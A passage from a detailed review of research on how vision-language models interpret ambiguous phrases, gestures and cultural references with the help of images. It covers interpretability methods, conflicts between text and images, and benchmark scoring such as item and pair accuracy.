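*Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize when different cultures appear in one picture. The researchers generated 1,023 comic images and asked open models which cultures the background belonged to, which objects represented a culture, whether the cultures conflicted, and which objects were responsible. InternLM-XC2.5 identified the background cultures in 46.0 percent of the images and the full set of objects in 50.9 percent, but it correctly described the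 conflict in only 1.94 percent. That last figure is difficult to interpret because Song and colleagues count any image with two distinct cultures as a conflict. By their rule the ramen shop near the Eiffel Tower is a conflict, but Kim and colleagues give the same scene as an everyday example of cultures mixing, so "no conflict" would be a reasonable answer.

### Gestures that are friendly in one country and rude in another

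Gesture tests can name the country instead of showing its scenery, which isolates the last step, knowing what a sign means there. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, recall that Richard Nixon caused offence in South America with a double "OK" sign, and that George H. W. Bush did so in Australia with an inward-facing V sign. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can offend people in Vietnam, particularly women. *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) mentions in passing that a thumbs-up means approval in many Western cultures and may offend in parts of the Middle East. It also points out that people adopt gestures from other cultures, so a list of national meanings can go out of date.

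Yerukola and colleagues assembled 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries, and had about five people judge each pair. They counted a gesture as offensive in a country if at least three judges called it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one called it hateful. They then showed vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier, a photograph of the gesture and asked how offensive it was in the named country.

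GPT-4o flagged 87 percent of the offensive gestures, but it also flagged 58 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a description of the scene, such as a man making the gesture at a women's gathering, reduced the share of harmless gestures that GPT-4o and similar models cleared from 30–42 percent to 15–33 percent. The added context made the models more likely to flag gestures but no better at distinguishing offensive ones from harmless ones.

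The researchers also asked about ten gestures that are harmless in the United States, referring to each by its American meaning, as in "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" When the gesture was offensive in the country named, GPT-4o approved it 82.8 percent of the time and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 90.5 percent. But when asked directly about offensiveness, GPT-4o recognised 86.7 percent of a sample of such gestures as offensive abroad. The difference seems to come from the wording, since a question that mentions luck suggests the American meaning, while one about offence prompts a warning.

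Neither response shows much knowledge of particular countries. In the direct test, GPT-4o correctly judged those gestures harmless in the United States only 30 percent of the time, so it was mostly calling them offensive everywhere. At the other extreme, Phi-3-vision approved an offensive gesture in only 12.9 percent of cases and PaliGemma in 15.5 percent. But the right answer in that test was always "no," so a model that said "no" every time would have had a perfect score. A better test would also ask about countries where the gesture is welcome and require both answers to be right, as pair accuracy does.

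The human judgments have limits too. The researchers recruited 268 judges by region rather than by country. These judges came from 51 countries, so at least 34 of the 85 countries had no judge. The researchers asked them, in English, whether others might take offence, and acknowledge that national borders are an imperfect stand-in for culture.

### Should a test infer a person's culture from a landmark?

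A Chinese tourist who posts "666" under a photograph of Notre-Dame most likely means it as praise, but that reading would be wrong under Wang and colleagues' answer key. The key relies on inferring a Christian community from the cathedral, and one writer's meaning from that community. However, many Parisians are not Christian, and many Christians wouldn't think of the beast when they see the number in a comment. Inferring people's beliefs from where they are is stereotyping, and training a model on many such items would reward it for doing so. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that scenery already influences models too much.

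The item has a reasonable defence. The model has to choose the better of two readings, and a listener who knows nothing else about the writer should use whatever evidence there is, so a 70 percent chance of praise is enough to choose praise. A model that ignores the landmark falls back on its usual reading, which also belongs to some culture. In the gesture study that reading was often the American one, so declining to guess where a person comes from can amount to treating everyone as American.

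The defence justifies choosing the likelier answer, but not treating it as certain. With a fixed key, a model that gives praise a probability of 0.70 gets the same mark as one that gives it 0.99, and a model that answers that the photograph doesn't settle the matter gets nothing. Scoring the probability would fix this. If 70 percent of such writers really mean praise, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.70 and 0.29 for a forecast of 0.99, so the overconfident model would do worse. Test builders would need to find out how people use the expression instead of deciding on one answer themselves. Yerukola and colleagues take a step in that direction by collecting several judgments per country and keeping the minority ones.

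Test builders could also use a picture that contains evidence about the writer. A screenshot of a Chinese livestream with viewers' comments scrolling past would make it almost certain that "666" follows Chinese usage, raising the probability that it means praise to nearly 0.95. To suggest the biblical "number of the beast" instead, the picture could show the number on a horror film poster or in an illustrated Bible. The model would still need the image to choose a meaning, but it would no longer have to assume that everyone in Paris uses the number the same way.

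## How image and text are combined inside a model, and why the usual meaning often wins

Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a reader should reach from a text and an image. A generative model combines the two through attention, layer by layer, with no step that multiplies a prior by a likelihood. Researchers find out which layers matter by changing the computation at particular layers and seeing how the answer changes.

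### Three ways to trace an answer

Attention knockout stops one group of tokens from attending to another. At each layer, a model scores every position that a token can attend to and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If three earlier tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Replacing the first score with minus infinity makes its weight zero and raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. If the probability of the right answer falls sharply, the model relied on the blocked connection. A small fall is less conclusive, because the block also strengthens the remaining connections.

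A second method decodes the intermediate layers. Normally a model converts a vector into word probabilities only after the last layer. Researchers can apply the same conversion earlier:

P_ℓ = softmax(E h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector at the last position after layer ℓ, E is the matrix that scores every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. An early layer may hold information in a form that E cannot decode, so a low probability doesn't prove the information is missing.

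Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. A researcher could run the bank sentence once with the photograph of the riverside and once with the one of the bank branch, then copy the vector at "bank" from the first run into the second. If the model's answer switched from finance to fishing, that vector would have carried the meaning. A successful patch shows what information the model passed along a route, while a knockout shows only that the information was useful.

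### From picture to question to answer

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used knockout and decoding on four LLaVA models, which join a CLIP image encoder to an existing language model. The models answered six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, or is to the left or right of a bed. Each type had about 920 questions on average, and the researchers analysed only those that the model answered correctly. The image tokens came first, then the question, and the answer began after the last position.

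In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, researchers stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image in nine layers at a time. This cut the probability of the right answer by about 60 percent when the block centred on the first four or so layers. Blocking around layer 10 caused a second drop, averaging about 21 percent for four of the six question types and less for the other two, which asked for comparison or logic.

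Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches that showed the relevant objects from all the others. Blocking the other patches produced most of the first fall, and blocking the object patches produced most of the second. They conclude that the question's words first receive information about the scene as a whole and later about the particular objects that matter. The first half of that conclusion is less secure, because the rest of a photograph usually contains far more patches than one door does, so blocking it removes more of the picture.

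Blocking the direct route from the image to the last position, where the answer forms, barely changed the results, apart from a slight effect on questions such as which part of the picture a dog is in. Blocking the route from the question's words to the last position cut the probability of the right answer by up to 30 percent, mostly in the middle layers. In these models, then, a picture affects the answer mainly by first changing the vectors of the words. Decoding at each layer fits this order, since the probability of the right answer rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 percent around the middle of the model. Later layers mostly capitalized the answer, changing "wood" to "Wood".

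*FlowMM* (2025), a study of how to make such models more efficient, found that attention in the shallow layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed mostly within the text or within the image, and that more of it crossed between them in deeper layers. This is compatible with the result above, despite the apparent difference, because a connection with a small weight can still carry essential information. The two results also come from different models, so layer numbers in one are a poor guide to the other.

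### Does "bank" follow the same route?

All six types of question are unambiguous. "Door" means the same thing in every photograph, and the model only has to find out something about the door. Applying these results to an ambiguous word is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe for the route that information takes through the model, because attention is the only way for information to move between positions and the architecture is the same whatever the question. If the riverside photograph comes before the text, "bank" and the words after it can take in information about the river, and the last position can then draw on them.

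It is much less certain what the vector at "bank" represents. The model might already represent the river sense at that word. The vector might instead keep a mostly financial meaning, which the model combines with the river only when it processes the question that follows. Or the model might never represent two senses, and simply match the answer options to the scene. All three could produce the right answer to Wang and colleagues' question about whether two people have misunderstood each other. Patching the vector at "bank" would help separate the first possibility from the others.

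Zhang and colleagues' results are also limited because they traced answers that the models got right. Such cases show how information from an image reaches the answer, but explaining why the usual meaning wins requires cases in which two sources of information compete.

### When text contradicts the picture

In the simplest such case, a model is given a picture and a false description of it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked ten models questions about pictures and added a short passage that supported a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote the passages, and the prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors. The researchers also recorded each model's answers from the picture alone and from the text alone. Text preference is the share of final answers that matched the text-only answer, among questions where the picture-only and text-only answers differed and the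 final answer matched one of them.

These are some of their results on 1,000 general questions, in percent:

| | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with a false passage | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 68.17 | 9.58 |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 70.75 | 27.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 50.79 | 29.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96 | 42.87 | 67.56 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.02 | 37.61 | 74.43 |
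| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 28.69 | 85.52 |

Adding the passage cost LLaVA-NeXT-7B about 50 points and Claude Sonnet none, although LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored higher without it. Ordinary accuracy on pictures is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when text conflicts with the picture. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how current ones perform.

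Deng and colleagues looked for causes and found that larger language models followed the text somewhat less, as seen in the three LLaVA-NeXT rows. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference only from 16.8 to 14.2 percent. Putting the text before the image made the bias worse. The researchers suggest that this comes from position biases inherited from the language model, but attention order may also contribute, because text tokens placed first cannot attend to the image tokens that follow.

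Their theoretical explanation is an imbalance in training. Developers usually start with a language model trained on a huge amount of text alone, then train it on a much smaller amount of text with images. The model therefore gets far more practice at continuing a passage than at correcting one against a photograph. This imbalance would also favour the usual reading of an ambiguous phrase, which the model learned from text before it received any images. Fine-tuning on examples with added text reduced the bias, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training on almost any weakness tends to reduce it.

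### Some models favour the picture

Deng and colleagues describe the bias as "blind faith in text", but other models favour the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. Deng and colleagues did not ask the second question, which reveals the bias towards images. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, often naming the object in the picture instead.

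Qwen2.5-VL was more balanced, except on CIFAR-10. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, it reported the image correctly 91.7 percent of the time and the caption 86.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, it reported the caption correctly 98.3 percent of the time but the image only 34.5 percent. The question asked only about the image, so the model should have ignored the caption, although relying on a caption when the picture is poor is sensible if the goal is to identify the object.

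To see whether the models had lost one of the inputs, Hua and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that recover a fact from a layer's vectors. After the early layers, probes could recover both the object in the picture and the object in the caption with high accuracy, whichever one the question asked about. Another probe detected whether the two agreed, and its accuracy approached 100 percent in the last layers. The models still answered with the wrong object, even though their vectors contained both.

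How strongly each input organised the vectors did predict the models' answers. The researchers sorted the vectors into clusters and measured how closely the clusters followed the pictures' labels and the captions' labels. The difference between the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy across the models, datasets and questions. In Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, the clusters changed to follow whichever input the question asked about. On CIFAR-100, they followed the captions even when the question was about the image.

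### Changing the outcome from inside

A correlation doesn't establish whether any part of the model controls the choice, so Hua and colleagues intervened on single attention heads, the calculations that run side by side in each attention layer. They multiplied the output of one head at a time by various amounts and found that some heads in Qwen2.5-VL pushed the answer toward the image, some toward the caption, and some toward whichever the question asked for. They called the last kind "router heads". The table gives accuracy in percent after they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten.

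| | Image, Pascal VOC | Caption, Pascal VOC | Image, CIFAR-10 | Caption, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head × 10 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image head × 10 | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head × 10 | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

Strengthening the image head makes the model rely more on the picture. This helps when the task depends on the picture but hurts otherwise, lowering accuracy on Pascal VOC captions by 31 points. Strengthening the router head improves reports of both the image and the caption on Pascal VOC, but even with the head's output at ten times its normal strength, Qwen2.5-VL still named fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. On a set of bird photographs, strengthening the router head lowered accuracy on captions from 78.1 to 73.2 percent. Several heads can shift the model's choice between image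 and text, but no single head controls it.

A similar test could help explain errors on ambiguous phrases. Suppose a model gives the usual reading when the picture calls for the other one. If strengthening an image head changes the answer, the model probably took in the visual evidence but gave it too little weight. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have connected the picture with the second reading.

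### When the picture contradicts what a model has learned

A false caption appears in the prompt, whereas the usual meaning of a phrase comes from what the model learned in training, so conflicts between images and learned knowledge are the closer comparison. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to contradict common knowledge, for example by turning a strawberry blue or making a fly larger than a strawberry. They then asked models about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about strawberries in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

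Three models of about 7 billion parameters answered more than 80 percent of the "this" questions, which ask about the pictured object, correctly even when the picture was altered. They did worse on the "most" questions, which ask about the world. On those about colour, LLaVA-Next fell from 84.17 percent correct with ordinary pictures, such as a red strawberry, to 37.91 percent with altered ones, and Qwen2-VL fell from 87.13 to 47.48 percent. On those about size, Qwen2-VL fell from 96.64 to 23.15 percent. The models often answered "most" questions with the colour or size shown in the picture.

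Decoding the layers showed how the probabilities of the learned answer and the picture's answer changed inside the models. When LLaVA-Next received a "most" question with an altered picture, the probability of the learned answer rose in the middle to late layers, but the picture's answer overtook it in the final layers. With a "this" question, the picture's answer was more probable by the middle layers and usually remained so. The more probable of the two answers changed at least once across the layers in 58 percent of LLaVA-Next's colour examples, but in only 25 percent of Qwen2-VL's.

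The researchers also found a way to shift the model's answers from learned knowledge towards the picture. For each picture, they took the vector at the last text token under the "this" question and subtracted the vector under the "most" question. They averaged these differences over the dataset and added the result, called a "steering vector", to the model's vectors while it answered. This changed an average of 92.5 percent of colour predictions and 74.6 percent of size predictions from the learned answer to the answer shown in the picture. Subtracting in the other order gives a vector meant to push the model towards learned knowledge.

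Pictures can easily override learned facts, but learned expectations sometimes win, and a phrase then keeps its usual meaning even when the picture contradicts it. In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues paired each question with three images, one that agrees with what the text suggests and two unusual ones that a model has to examine. People were almost always right, while GPT-4o scored 66.17 percent.

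The most likely explanation is that the two tasks need different things from the image. A model can answer a question about the colour of a blue strawberry directly from the image tokens. A picture beside an ambiguous phrase rarely gives the answer so directly. The model has to consider the less usual reading, recognise that the picture fits it better, and reject the reading it would normally choose. Colour questions don't test the first step and barely test the other two, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can interpret idioms. Some of Wang and colleagues' published transcripts, which give models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, show where this longer process can fail.

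### The heater

Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so readers have to work out where each word ends. The sentence 我家热得快炸了 can be divided in two ways. The usual division, 我家热得 | 快炸了, gives "my house is so hot that it's about to explode", an exaggeration about the weather. The other, 我家热得快 | 炸了, contains the noun 热得快 (literally "heats fast"), the everyday name for an immersion heater, a rod that heats a bucket of water. The sentence then means "our immersion heater has blown up".

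Wang and colleagues paired the sentence with two pictures, one of a man in a wet T-shirt and one of a steaming bucket with a heating rod. The answer options were that the house is very hot and that the heater has broken down. Every model answered correctly with the picture of the man, but InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B explained their answer from the words alone, without mentioning the picture. These two models would presumably have given the same response with any picture.

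When shown the picture of the bucket, InternVL2.5 chose the "hot house" meaning both when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it described a steaming bucket of water, inferred from the steam that the water was hot, translated the sentence in the usual way and concluded that the person's home was extremely hot. It recognised most of the scene but never divided the sentence differently, so it missed the word for "heater" and could only connect the picture to heat. It also said that the heating device was not necessarily faulty, but this doesn't prove that it had recognised the rod, because one of the answer options mentioned a heater.

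Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the clearer case. Its direct answer was right, but when it reasoned first, it called the sentence an exaggerated way to say that something is very hot. It then described a yellow heating rod in a container of water with steam rising, and concluded that the heater was working and making the house hot. The model recognized what was in the picture but linked it to the wrong reading of the sentence.

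The order of the steps probably contributed. Once Qwen had written the usual translation, that translation became part of its own input and favoured the usual reading, though it added no information. This is the same double counting as treating a photograph and its caption as independent evidence. One item can't establish this, however, and with two options the correct direct answer could have been luck.

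MiniCPM-o 2.6 got the bucket right because it divided the sentence differently, translating it as "My home's instant heater is about to explode". This translation is slightly off because it uses the character 快 twice, once in the name of the heater and once to mean "about to". It was still good enough for the multiple-choice question.

The image only partly supports the correct answer. The bucket of steaming water is good evidence that the speaker is talking about a heater, but it shows a heater that works, and the correct option says the heater has broken down. Qwen was right that the heater in the picture was working, and its conclusion would have been much harder to defend if the picture had shown a burnt-out rod.

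### The white flag

The Malay sentence "Pasukan itu angkat bendera putih" says that a team raised the white flag. As in English, this can mean that they surrendered or that they lifted a white piece of cloth. The right answer is surrender when the picture shows paintball players behind sandbags, one of them with a white flag, and the literal meaning when it shows a person holding up a white flag in an open field.

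When InternVL2.5 replied with only a letter, it got both versions wrong, choosing the literal reading for the paintball game and surrender for the field. When it reasoned first, it answered "surrender" both times. For the field, it described the person and the flag correctly but said that raising such a flag typically signifies surrender. It rejected the literal option because physically holding up a flag was "not the primary meaning" of the phrase.

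Here the model detected the flag, and the answer options listed both readings, so its error was in weighing them. In terms of Bayes' rule, it chose surrender because the phrase's usual meaning had the higher prior probability, and it did not account for how much more likely the picture was under the literal reading. It used the picture only to confirm that there was a flag.

The prior was fairly reasonable, though, and the evidence against it was weak. Someone raises a flag in both pictures, so the literal option is true of both, but only the paintball game has an opponent to surrender to. The sentence also mentions a team, which suits a contest better than a lone person in a field. A picture of a team hoisting a plain white flag on a pole at a sports day might support the literal reading better.

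Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "surrender" for both pictures when it answered directly and got both right when it reasoned first. But it chose the literal reading because it falsely claimed that people usually raise a white flag to show strength or spirit at a celebration. It would still be scored as having resolved the ambiguity.

### Was it seeing or linking?

In these two items the models mostly recognised what was in the picture but failed later, at different points. InternVL2.5 never produced the second reading of the heater sentence. It did produce the second reading of the flag, but dismissed it. In a third item the error came later still. Given a cartoon of a chicken at a table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the chicken was about to eat, which is the right reading of "The chicken is ready to eat". But when asked what the chicken was going to eat, it chose "chicken" over "chicken feed".

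Models can also fail to recognise what an image shows. One Malay sentence says that the speaker bought nasi lemak, a dish of coconut rice, and sambal sotong, squid in chilli paste. The picture for one reading shows the two as separate purchases. InternVL2.5 described rice, a dark sauce and what looked like toasted bread, and found no sign of the squid as a separate dish. It still chose the option in which the squid was separate, and the answer was counted as correct.

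A model's written reasoning is itself generated text, and it may leave out whatever actually determined the answer. The probes offer better evidence because they read the vectors directly, and they also showed that the models held the right information but answered from the wrong source. However, Hua and colleagues' captions named a different object from the one in the picture, which is easier to detect than a second way of dividing a Chinese sentence. For the ambiguous phrases, the transcripts suggest that the models more likely failed to link the image to the text, but they don't settle the question.

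### When an irrelevant picture changes a word

A model that simply gave images more weight would make the opposite mistake more often. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that don't depend on any particular picture. Models rated about 2,000 English words for concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5, and a similar number for imagery, meaning how easily a word brings an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7. Large groups of people had already rated the same words. The models received each word with no image, a white image, random noise, a photograph found by searching for the word, or a photograph meant for another word.

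Adding a photograph found for the word often made the models' ratings more accurate for words that are easy to picture and less accurate for words that are not. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's root mean square error against human ratings fell from 1.11 without an image to 1.01 with a photograph for high-imagery words, but rose from 1.64 to 2.34 for low-imagery words. Gemma 3's error on low-imagery words rose from 1.66 to 2.67. The models tended to rate words higher when a photograph was present, as if a picture of something related to the word made the word itself easier to picture.

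That inference is understandable, and people make it too. Jiang and colleagues had 50 people rate 500 of the words, half the time with a white image and half with a photograph. Their ratings were also higher with the photographs, though the models' ratings usually rose more. The table shows the average rise on the 7-point scale, sorted by how well three annotators thought the photograph matched the word.

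| | Unrelated photograph | Weak match | Clear match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Pixtral | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.91 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The first column matters most. When a photograph had nothing to do with the word, people almost entirely ignored it, changing their ratings by 0.05, while Pixtral raised its rating by 1.65. The boundaries between the columns are rough, because the annotators agreed only moderately and had helped write the study, but a gap this large doesn't depend on exactly where the boundaries lie.

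For example, people rated the concreteness of the word "nature" at 2.92. Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 when shown a white image or noise, and 5 when shown either of two real photographs. Jiang and colleagues estimated each token's contribution to the answer, and the image tokens' share grew from 0.2 percent with the white image to 7.8 and 9.9 percent with the photographs. More broadly, photographs moved the model's final-layer vectors away from those it produced without an image, and probes recovered the human ratings less accurately from the text vectors. White images and noise changed little. The internal changes and the errors occurred together, but these results don't show that one caused the other.

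This error resembles the one about strawberries. "How concrete is the word 'nature'?" is about the word in general, just as "most strawberries" is about strawberries in general, but the models' answers to both were partly about the picture. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant and that it should judge the word alone reduced its errors mainly on low-imagery words. The ordinary prompt still did better on concrete words because the picture had been useful for those.

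Unrelated pictures often stay in a conversation's context. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary tutor that still has an illustration from an earlier exchange in its context when a student asks about an abstract word. An earlier picture might also affect how a model interprets an ambiguous word. If a user shares a photograph of a riverside holiday and later writes "I have to go to the bank before it closes", the model can still attend to the image tokens for the river when it processes "bank". The study tested ratings of single words, so it did not show this effect, but if an unrelated photograph can raise a model's ratings, it may also influence which meaning the model chooses.

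## Testing the same phrase with different images

Measuring how often a model falls back on a phrase's usual reading requires many phrases, because a transcript shows only how the model went wrong on one. Each phrase needs a separate image for every reading, and the right answer must change with the image. The model receives each image in a separate query, so it can't compare them.

Researchers count the results in two ways. Let e(k, i) be 1 if the model answers phrase k correctly with image i, and 0 if it doesn't:

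item accuracy = (1 / number of items) × Σ_k Σ_i e(k, i)

pair accuracy = (1 / number of phrases) × Σ_k Π_i e(k, i)

Item accuracy adds up the scores for individual answers. Pair accuracy multiplies the scores for all the answers about a phrase, so one mistake reduces that phrase's score to zero. Pair accuracy also works for phrases with three or more images.

### Reading the two scores together

The table shows what different ways of answering would score with two images and two options. The first row is a model that ignores the image, and the last three rows are hypothetical models that all have an item accuracy of 80 percent.

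| How the model answers | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer for both images | 50 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 25 |
| Gets 60 percent of phrases fully right, repeats one answer on the rest | 80 | 60 |
| Has an 80 percent chance on every image, independently | 80 | 64 |
| Gets 80 percent of phrases fully right, swaps the two answers on the rest | 80 | 80 |

If item accuracy is p and pair accuracy is q, the model gets exactly one image right for a fraction 2(p − q) of the phrases and neither right for 1 + q − 2p. These fractions can't be negative, so q must lie between 2p − 1 and p. If a published q is outside that range, the published scores contain a mistake.

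Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, is a real example of the first row. On the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built, it scored 51.0 percent on items and 9.1 percent on pairs, well below the pair accuracy of random guessing. The pattern is clearest for sentences such as "The man looked at a boy talking to a telephone", where either the man or the boy is talking. The benchmark has 100 of these sentences, each with two images. Gemma3-4B answered 105 of the 200 items correctly and got both images right for 5 sentences. That leaves 95 correct answers for the other 95 sentences, or exactly one each, so it chose the same reading for both images in those sentences.

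Small size doesn't fully explain this. Qwen3-VL-4B has about as many parameters but scored 78.2 percent on items and 57.0 percent on pairs, better than the much larger Gemma3-27B, which scored 71.7 and 43.9.

### Models up to early 2025

In *MMA*, Wang, Song and colleagues tested 25 models on multiple-choice questions about ambiguous texts, asking each question with two different images. On average, the models answered correctly with both images for 53.22 percent of the questions, compared with 88.97 percent for people. If a model's two answers were independent, 53 percent accuracy on pairs would correspond to about 73 percent accuracy on individual answers, so most of these models were clearly using the images some of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 78.9 percent, and proprietary models outscored open ones by an average of 16.78 points.

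These models did better on ambiguous words than on ambiguous sentence structure, probably because the senses of a word usually refer to different things, so recognising one object in the image is enough. Two readings of a sentence's structure often involve the same objects, so the model has to work out who is doing what to whom.

The average of 53.22 percent may be slightly too low. An earlier version of the study by Wang, Song and colleagues, with 261 questions and 24 models, gave the same average, and its top model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 74.32 percent. Adding only a model that scored 78.9 percent would have raised the average to about 54.2, so either the selection of models also changed or nobody recalculated the figure. The difference is about a point, so the conclusion that these models failed nearly half of the pairs still holds.

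### Sentence structure in 2026

Lee and colleagues tested only structural ambiguity, using newer models. They started from TAB, a set of ambiguous sentences that other researchers had written for image generators, extending Berzak and colleagues' corpus. They removed sentences whose meaning a picture couldn't settle, then used a GPT-4o model to write more of the same kind until they had 100 for each of seven patterns. Each of the 700 sentences has two or three clear paraphrases, 1,503 in total, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a picture for each paraphrase. About half of the pictures are cartoons and the rest look like photographs.

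Image generators can easily draw the wrong thing, so two people who had not helped build the benchmark checked every picture. They saw each picture with the candidate paraphrases, but not the ambiguous sentence, and chose the paraphrase that fitted best. They picked the intended one 92.9 percent of the time. This is a rough human baseline for the models, which had nearly the same task but also saw the ambiguous sentence and were told to decide by the image instead of by what sounded plausible.

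| Pattern and example | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro, item | Gemini 3.1 Pro, pair | GPT-5.2, item | GPT-5.2, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase ("looked at a boy talking to a telephone") | 96.5 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Prepositional phrase ("approached the chair with a bag") | 92.5 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 89.0 |
| Pronoun ("the bird and the butterfly; it is red") | 94.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
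| Adjective ("the green chair and bag") | 89.5 | 90.5 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 76.0 |
| Verb scope ("a horse and a bird flying") | 94.5 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 66.0 |
| Omitted phrase ("The lion eats the chicken. Also the cat.") | 89.6 | 83.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 37.0 |
| Conjunction ("the laptop or the pen and the book") | 93.3 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| All | 92.9 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 67.1 |

On three patterns, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the intended reading slightly more often than the two people did. Some of its remaining errors there probably come from pictures that don't show the intended reading. The two people did better on three other patterns, by 10 points for verb scope, 8 for conjunctions and 6 for omitted phrases, so the model was missing something there that people could see.

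The table's figure of 71.1 percent for GPT-5.2's item accuracy on omitted-phrase sentences is probably a misprint. If the model got only 37 of the 100 sentences fully right, its item accuracy can't be higher than about 69 percent, and its overall score implies about 67 percent.

Pair scores for conjunctions are low partly because each sentence has three readings and three images, and a model has to get all three right. Gemini's item accuracy was about the same for conjunctions as for verb scope, but its pair accuracy was 13 points lower. A model with an 85 percent chance of getting each image right would get all three right 61 percent of the time if its answers were independent, and Gemini did so 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would succeed on 3.7 percent of these sentences. Lee and colleagues give 11.1 percent, which would be correct for two images.

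GPT-5.2 scored 31 percent, below the 39 percent expected if its answers were independent. Lee and colleagues looked for reasons in the written reasoning of a different model, Qwen3-VL-32B. In one picture for "The girl holds the laptop or the pen and the book", a pen is tucked into the girl's clothing, and the model counted it as something she was holding. In a picture of a lion and a cat both chasing a chicken, the model took the cat for prey, apparently because the cat was a step ahead of the lion. In both cases, the model recognised all of the animals and objects but assigned them the wrong roles.

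### Do the best models follow the image or slip at random?

Lee and colleagues point out that pair accuracy in their results is close to the square or cube of item accuracy, as it would be if the answers were independent. They infer that models don't consistently track how a change in the image changes the meaning.

When a model chooses the same reading for both images of a sentence, this suggests that it falls back on one reading when it is unsure. That inference is sound for weak models but hard to draw for the strongest one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four patterns with exactly two images per sentence, it failed 63 of 400 sentences, and for 58 of those it chose the same reading both times. A model that made occasional unrelated mistakes would produce nearly the same result, because it would seldom miss both images of the same sentence. At 88.9 percent accuracy on individual images, a model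 that falls back on one reading would get both images right for 77.8 percent of sentences, and a model that makes unrelated mistakes would do so for 79.0 percent.

Scoring the usual and unusual readings of each sentence separately would distinguish the two explanations. If the errors fell mostly on unusual readings, the prior would be the cause, and using clearer pictures or making the model weight the image more heavily might help. If the errors were spread evenly, the cause would more likely be ordinary mistakes in recognising what a picture shows.

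Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher with photograph-like images (92.2 percent on items and 84.3 percent on pairs) than with cartoons (83.4 and 67.3 percent). Lee and colleagues suggest this is because models have trained on more natural images than cartoons. DALL-E 3 may also have drawn the cartoons less faithfully, and the human check can't rule that out because it doesn't separate the two styles.

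Reasoning before answering did not help overall. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL had lower item accuracy than the ordinary versions at all three sizes: 65.9 percent against 78.2 for the smallest, 71.1 against 72.5 for the middle one and 78.9 against 81.9 for the largest. For the largest version, though, reasoning raised pair accuracy on verb phrases from 72 to 85 percent, while lowering it on conjunctions from 48 to 20 percent. In one of the omitted-phrase examples, the model kept reconsidering whether a buffalo was attacking a zebra and never settled on an answer.

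### Three languages and extra options

*MUCAR* is broader than either of these benchmarks. It has 1,278 items in 501 groups, with 582 items in English, 364 in Chinese and 332 in Malay. They range from puns to cultural items such as "666". Wang and colleagues tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier, with and without added distractors, which are wrong answer options meant to confuse the models.

| | Item, plain | Pair, plain | Item, distractors | Pair, distractors |
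|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | 63.32 | 37.32 | 57.31 | 29.94 |
| GPT-4o | 60.13 | 34.96 | 44.51 | 23.92 |
| Idefics3-8B | 58.91 | 32.38 | 56.37 | 28.14 |
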